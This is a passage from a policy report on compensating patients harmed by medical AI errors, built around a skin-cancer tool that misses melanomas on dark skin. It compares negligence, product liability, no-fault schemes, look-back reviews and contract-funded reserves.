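Holm and colleagues favour compensating patients without requiring proof of fault. Patients would qualify if the outcome was both unexpected and harmful. Nobody would need to ask why the software failed, why the clinician followed it or whether another system would have done better. Holm and colleagues also argue that negligence law will help patients less as AI improves, because it is usually reasonable to follow a tool that is more accurate than most doctors.

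Actual schemes are narrower than this test. In New Zealand, a registered health professional has to give or direct the treatment. Grace meets that condition because her GP used the tool, but Tom, who followed a chatbot's advice about ibuprofen, does not. Grace would also have to show that the ten-month delay made her cancer worse. Claims like hers seem to be harder to win than most, since RNZ (2025) reports that ACC accepted 1,103 claims for omitted treatment in recent years and rejected 1,268.

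In Sweden, Grace could claim on either of two grounds. The first is a wrong diagnosis, which the insurer judges by what an experienced specialist would have done. She qualifies if a skin specialist would have recognised the melanoma, whatever the software did. The second is the failure or incorrect handling of a medical device. She would need this ground if a specialist would have missed the cancer and only a properly working tool could have found it.

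That second ground may be difficult to use. Sitell concludes in a law thesis, *Patientskadeersättning i den artificiella intelligensens tidsålder* (2025), that patients will struggle to prove that an opaque AI device was defective and that the defect caused their injury. Danish figures suggest that insurers rarely rely on equipment faults of any kind. Patienterstatningen's *Behandlingsskader Landstal 2025* (2026) shows that Denmark's scheme accepted 3,482 claims in 2025, 18 of them under its rule on faulty equipment and about 71% under a specialist standard similar to Sweden's.

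Sitell proposes that the law presume a defect in some cases, let courts order manufacturers to hand over logs, and revise the specialist standard because software now also reads images. The last change matters most in the long run because, if AI finds cancers that no specialist can see, a hospital whose tool has stopped working will escape liability under a standard based on specialists.

#### A fund for AI errors only

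Some proposals would cover only harm from AI. *Gaps in the Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a fund modelled on the US programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. Holm and colleagues see an AI fund as a possible first step towards a general scheme.

An AI-only fund would be cheaper to start than a scheme that covers every wrong diagnosis, but it would create two problems that the broader scheme avoids. It would bring back much of the argument that no-fault schemes are meant to prevent, because when software and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the fund would have to decide whether this was an AI error. It would also treat patients unequally. Ben could claim because software analysed his scan, while a patient with the same missed cancer would have to sue because only a radiologist read hers.

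### Three claims for Grace

#### Negligence

Suppose Grace can show that prompt treatment would probably have cured her. Her claim against her GP is still weak if an official body had recommended the tool and the GP used it as intended. She has a better claim against the hospital if it never asked how the tool performed on dark skin, because researchers have warned for years that such tools may perform worse on it.

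She also has to show that the tool's weakness on dark skin caused the delay. If the tool had worked as well on dark skin as on light, it would have missed four of the 40 cancers instead of 12. The weakness therefore caused eight of the 12 misses, but the totals don't show which eight. On these figures alone, each of the 12 patients has a two-in-three chance of being one of the eight, which is enough in a civil court.

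But 40 cancers is a small sample, so the tool's true miss rate on dark skin could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. At 18%, the chance falls to 44%, and none of the 12 would pass the test, although some of them were certainly injured. Experts could improve on these averages by running a corrected version of the tool on each patient's photograph. If the new version flags Grace's melanoma, she has evidence about her own case.

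#### Product liability

The United Kingdom's product liability law probably doesn't cover standalone software. Under the new EU rules, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose its test results by skin tone. A tool that misses three times as many cancers in one group as its instructions state is probably defective. Holm and colleagues think strict liability works best for systematic errors like this.

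It works much less well for Colin, an invented patient with light skin whose melanoma the tool also missed. The manufacturer had warned that the tool would miss 10% of cancers, so missing his doesn't show a defect, and he may get nothing even if he is as ill as Grace.

#### No-fault

In Sweden, both patients could claim for a wrong diagnosis if an experienced specialist would have found the cancer. Neither would have to explain the software or compare miss rates, but they would have to show that the delay probably injured them. A patient whose cancer was already incurable at the first appointment would therefore get little or nothing.

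### Does no-fault payment weaken deterrence?

Critics argue that if a fund pays for every injury, hospitals and manufacturers have less reason to prevent them. This is fair criticism of a fund with a flat charge. Suppose two manufacturers supply equal numbers of assessments and split the fund's costs equally. Injuries from the first one's tool cost £1 million a year, and injuries from the second one's cost £5 million. The second could spend £1.5 million a year on better testing and cut the cost of its injuries by £2 million a year. Under the equal split, its charge would fall by only £1 million, so it would lose £500,000 a year.

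If the fund charges each manufacturer for the injuries its own tool causes, the second manufacturer saves the full £2 million and so has a reason to pay for the tests. Holm and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the fund pays the patient and then recovers the money from the manufacturer, so the patient doesn't have to wait while the fund and the manufacturer argue.

Swedish insurers can already recover payments this way when product liability law covers the injury, but the 1992 act covers only physical products. The Swedish government's proposal *En ny produktansvarslag* (2026) would extend liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. The old act would still apply to products already on the market, so insurers would themselves have to pay for errors by many existing tools.

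Charging manufacturers by their claims record also has weaknesses. The fund has to know which product and version contributed to each injury. A small manufacturer could face a large bill after one unlucky case, and a tool that mainly harms people who don't claim will look safe. The fund could address this by basing part of the charge on error rates from random checks, reported separately for each patient group. It should also charge hospitals by record. Otherwise, a hospital that gives its reviewers 29 seconds per case will pay no more than one that gives them enough time to read each case.

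The present system isn't a strong deterrent either. Few harmed patients sue, and NHS Resolution's schemes pay when they do. In Sweden, the insurer Löf reports that avoidable injuries have become less frequent in areas with long-running safety work, such as childbirth and joint replacement. Löf is partly judging its own programme, and its findings don't show that no-fault payment caused the improvement. But they are some evidence that care can become safer without the threat of a negligence claim.

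### How redress for product harm stalls

Medical products have recently harmed people in England on a large scale. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can seriously harm an unborn child if taken during pregnancy. Surgeons used pelvic mesh to treat incontinence and prolapse. The Patient Safety Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) estimates that up to 20,000 children were exposed to valproate between 1973 and 2017 and that mesh harmed around 10,000 patients.

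Of 1,252 legal cases about mesh between 2014 and 2024, 356 ended in damages and 678 ended without any.

An independent review recommended a redress scheme in 2020, and the government apologised that year. It later asked the Commissioner, Henrietta Hughes, to work out how a scheme could operate. The Hughes Report of February 2024 proposed that patients first receive a fixed interim payment, and later a sum based on their individual needs. Patients would also help to design the scheme and get better care and support.

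By July 2026, the government had given neither a full response nor a timetable. In October 2025, Hughes used her legal power to demand information for the first time. In reply, the health minister described work on services, including a pilot for people exposed to medicines before birth and an audit of mesh centres. But the minister also said that the health department had no authority to provide compensation, which was a matter for the Treasury and the prime minister's office. The then health secretary, Wes Streeting, promised progress towards a decision within the current Parliament. Hughes wrote to the prime minister in March 2026 and had received no answer when she published her report.

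Six years after the apology, patients still lack a timetable. The scheme could cost a great deal and last for decades, which justifies care but doesn't explain why there is still no timetable. The apology came before anyone had agreed who would pay, and the department that dealt with the patients couldn't commit the money. A scheme for AI injuries could avoid this if the law set out who pays and who decides before the first large failure.

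The interim payment is also worth copying because a fixed sum can reach people before anyone has assessed their losses in detail. Pi and Proctor describe such a payment in the Netherlands, where the government gave €30,000 to families that an algorithm had wrongly linked to benefits fraud. A fixed sum is too little for some families and more than others lost, so it works best as a first instalment.

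### Remedies other than money

Harmed patients in Britain more often want care, an explanation or an apology than money, and a hospital can provide all three without waiting for a court. *The Harmed Patients Pathway* (2025), by AvMA and the Harmed Patients Alliance, asks providers to make six commitments: to communicate honestly, arrange support, involve patients in investigations, let them contribute to safety work, treat them no differently if they sue or complain elsewhere, and put people's wellbeing first.

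A patient who may still have an undetected cancer needs urgent reassessment before any of this. If someone reports that a patch the software rated low-risk is growing, a dermatologist should see them within days, and the hospital can investigate the software afterwards.

Grace should then get an explanation of what the tool and her GP each did. Under the pathway, she would have one contact person, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. For an AI error, the evidence should include the rating, the software version and the error rates by skin tone. The apology has to be about her, and the pathway does not count a generic letter. "We are sorry for any delay you experienced" would not acknowledge that the hospital had bought a tool without checking whether it worked for her.

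Her records need correcting as well. A future doctor who reads "low-risk lesion, left foot" might think she once had a harmless mole. The hospital should add a clear correction but keep the original rating, because investigators will need it.

Support for people harmed by AI could mean counselling, help with travel to treatment or an independent adviser. Pi and Proctor found that organisations rarely offer psychological support after AI harm, and that seeking redress can add to the distress. The pathway's term for this added distress is "compounded harm".

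The pathway's weakness is that it is voluntary, and many of its promises are only to "strive" to do something. A regulator or funder could turn some of these promises into duties with deadlines, such as providing a named contact within two working days. The parts that are harder to measure depend on how staff behave. Assame and colleagues conclude from 121 publications that a hospital's culture can influence its response to harm more than law or policy does.

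Good explanations may reduce litigation. Research by NHS Resolution in 2018, which Assame and colleagues cite, found that people sued out of frustration when they got no open investigation or apology. But a hospital shouldn't use an apology to talk a patient out of a claim, because a patient who can no longer work also needs the money.

### Putting harm to a group right

A settlement for Grace would not help the seven patients who don't know they have cancer. They need a look-back review, in which the hospital traces and rechecks everyone the fault may have affected.

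The tool rated 3,600 of the 4,000 patients with dark skin as low-risk. If the hospital kept their photographs, dermatologists can re-read them without seeing the tool's ratings. At three minutes each, this takes 180 hours. If 5% of the photographs look suspicious, 180 patients need an appointment. The costs might be:

| Task | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading photographs | 180 hours at £120 | £21,600 |
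| Writing to or phoning patients | 3,600 at £5 | £18,000 |
| Appointments | 180 at £200 | £36,000 |
| **Total** | | **£75,600** |

If the hospital has deleted the photographs, it has to invite all 3,600 patients back, and the appointments alone cost £720,000. The review also takes longer, which gives the seven cancers more time to grow. Photographs won't reveal every cancer, so the letters should tell patients which changes to look for and how to get a quick appointment.

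#### Suspending the tool

The hospital also has to decide whether to switch off the tool, which assesses about 385 patients a week. Dermatologists would need 19 hours a week to read all the photographs themselves, or about two hours to read only those of patients with dark skin.

Partial suspension would give patients with dark skin more accurate answers, but they could wait much longer for them. Dermatologists might take six weeks to read a photograph that the tool reads in a minute. The hospital should use partial suspension only if it can guarantee that these patients will not wait longer than is safe. Otherwise, it should find more dermatologists or suspend the tool for everyone, so that all patients share the delay.

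Pi and Proctor cite the idea of an "algorithmic imprint", the effects that remain after an organisation withdraws an algorithm. For example, some students had already lost opportunities by the time British exam boards abandoned grades set by an algorithm. In health services, the imprint includes false reassurance, since a patient who was told that a patch of skin was harmless may ignore it for years.

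#### Claiming together

A collective claim spreads the cost of lawyers and experts. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved organisations can sue on behalf of a group of consumers to stop an unlawful practice or seek compensation. Pi and Proctor note that breaches of the AI Act can lead to such actions. They also recommend collective mediation or arbitration, which is cheaper but requires each person to opt in.

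The look-back has to come before the claim, because the seven undiagnosed patients can't join until someone tells them that the tool missed their cancer. The look-back also produces the evidence for the claim, since nobody knows that the tool missed 12 of 40 cancers until the hospital has checked.

A court would award most of the 3,600 patients little money, because nearly all of them had no cancer and the less reliable test did them no physical injury. They still deserve to know that the test was less reliable. Legal action to stop the practice would be more useful to the wider group than a claim for compensation, because an order to correct or withdraw the tool would protect them the next time they are tested.

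| Remedy | Grace | The seven undiagnosed patients | Other patients with dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Compensation, if she proves breach and causation | Nothing until they learn of the cancer and sue | No direct benefit |
| EU product claim | Compensation, if the tool is defective | Nothing until they learn of the cancer and sue | A safer tool, if the cost persuades the manufacturer |
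| Swedish no-fault scheme | Compensation with less to prove | Nothing until they learn of the cancer and claim | A safer tool, if the insurer traces the fault and acts on it |
| Look-back and suspension | An explanation, but no money | An urgent appointment | A check of their photograph and protection from further errors |

No single remedy helps everyone, so a good scheme has to connect different remedies. Whoever upholds Grace's claim should have the power to order a look-back, and whoever runs the look-back should give each patient they identify a pre-filled claim form.

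### Using contracts to pay for it

A hospital can arrange much of this when it buys the tool, without a new law. The contract could require the manufacturer to report error rates by skin tone, keep each software version, and pay for a review of past cases if the tool misses many more cancers in any group than its instructions state.

The manufacturer could put £2 from each assessment into a reserve. After 40,000 assessments, the reserve would hold £80,000, enough to pay for the look-back if the hospital has kept the photographs. Another £6 per assessment would provide £240,000, enough for an interim payment of £20,000 to each of the 12 patients. Insurance would have to cover larger awards.

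The hospital would probably pay for some of this through a higher price. But a manufacturer with good results on dark skin could charge less to accept these terms than one that had never tested on it, so the offers would give the hospital some evidence of how well each tool works on dark skin. Money left in the reserve when the contract ends could go back to the manufacturer, which would reward it for a tool with few serious errors.

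The reserve should be in a separate account that the manufacturer's creditors can't reach, because a small company could go bankrupt after a serious failure. The hospital shouldn't decide alone when to use it, because a hospital that orders a look-back has to admit that it relied on a faulty tool, and it may prefer to wait for more evidence. An independent clinician and a patient representative could have the power to start the look-back once the error rate passes the agreed limit.
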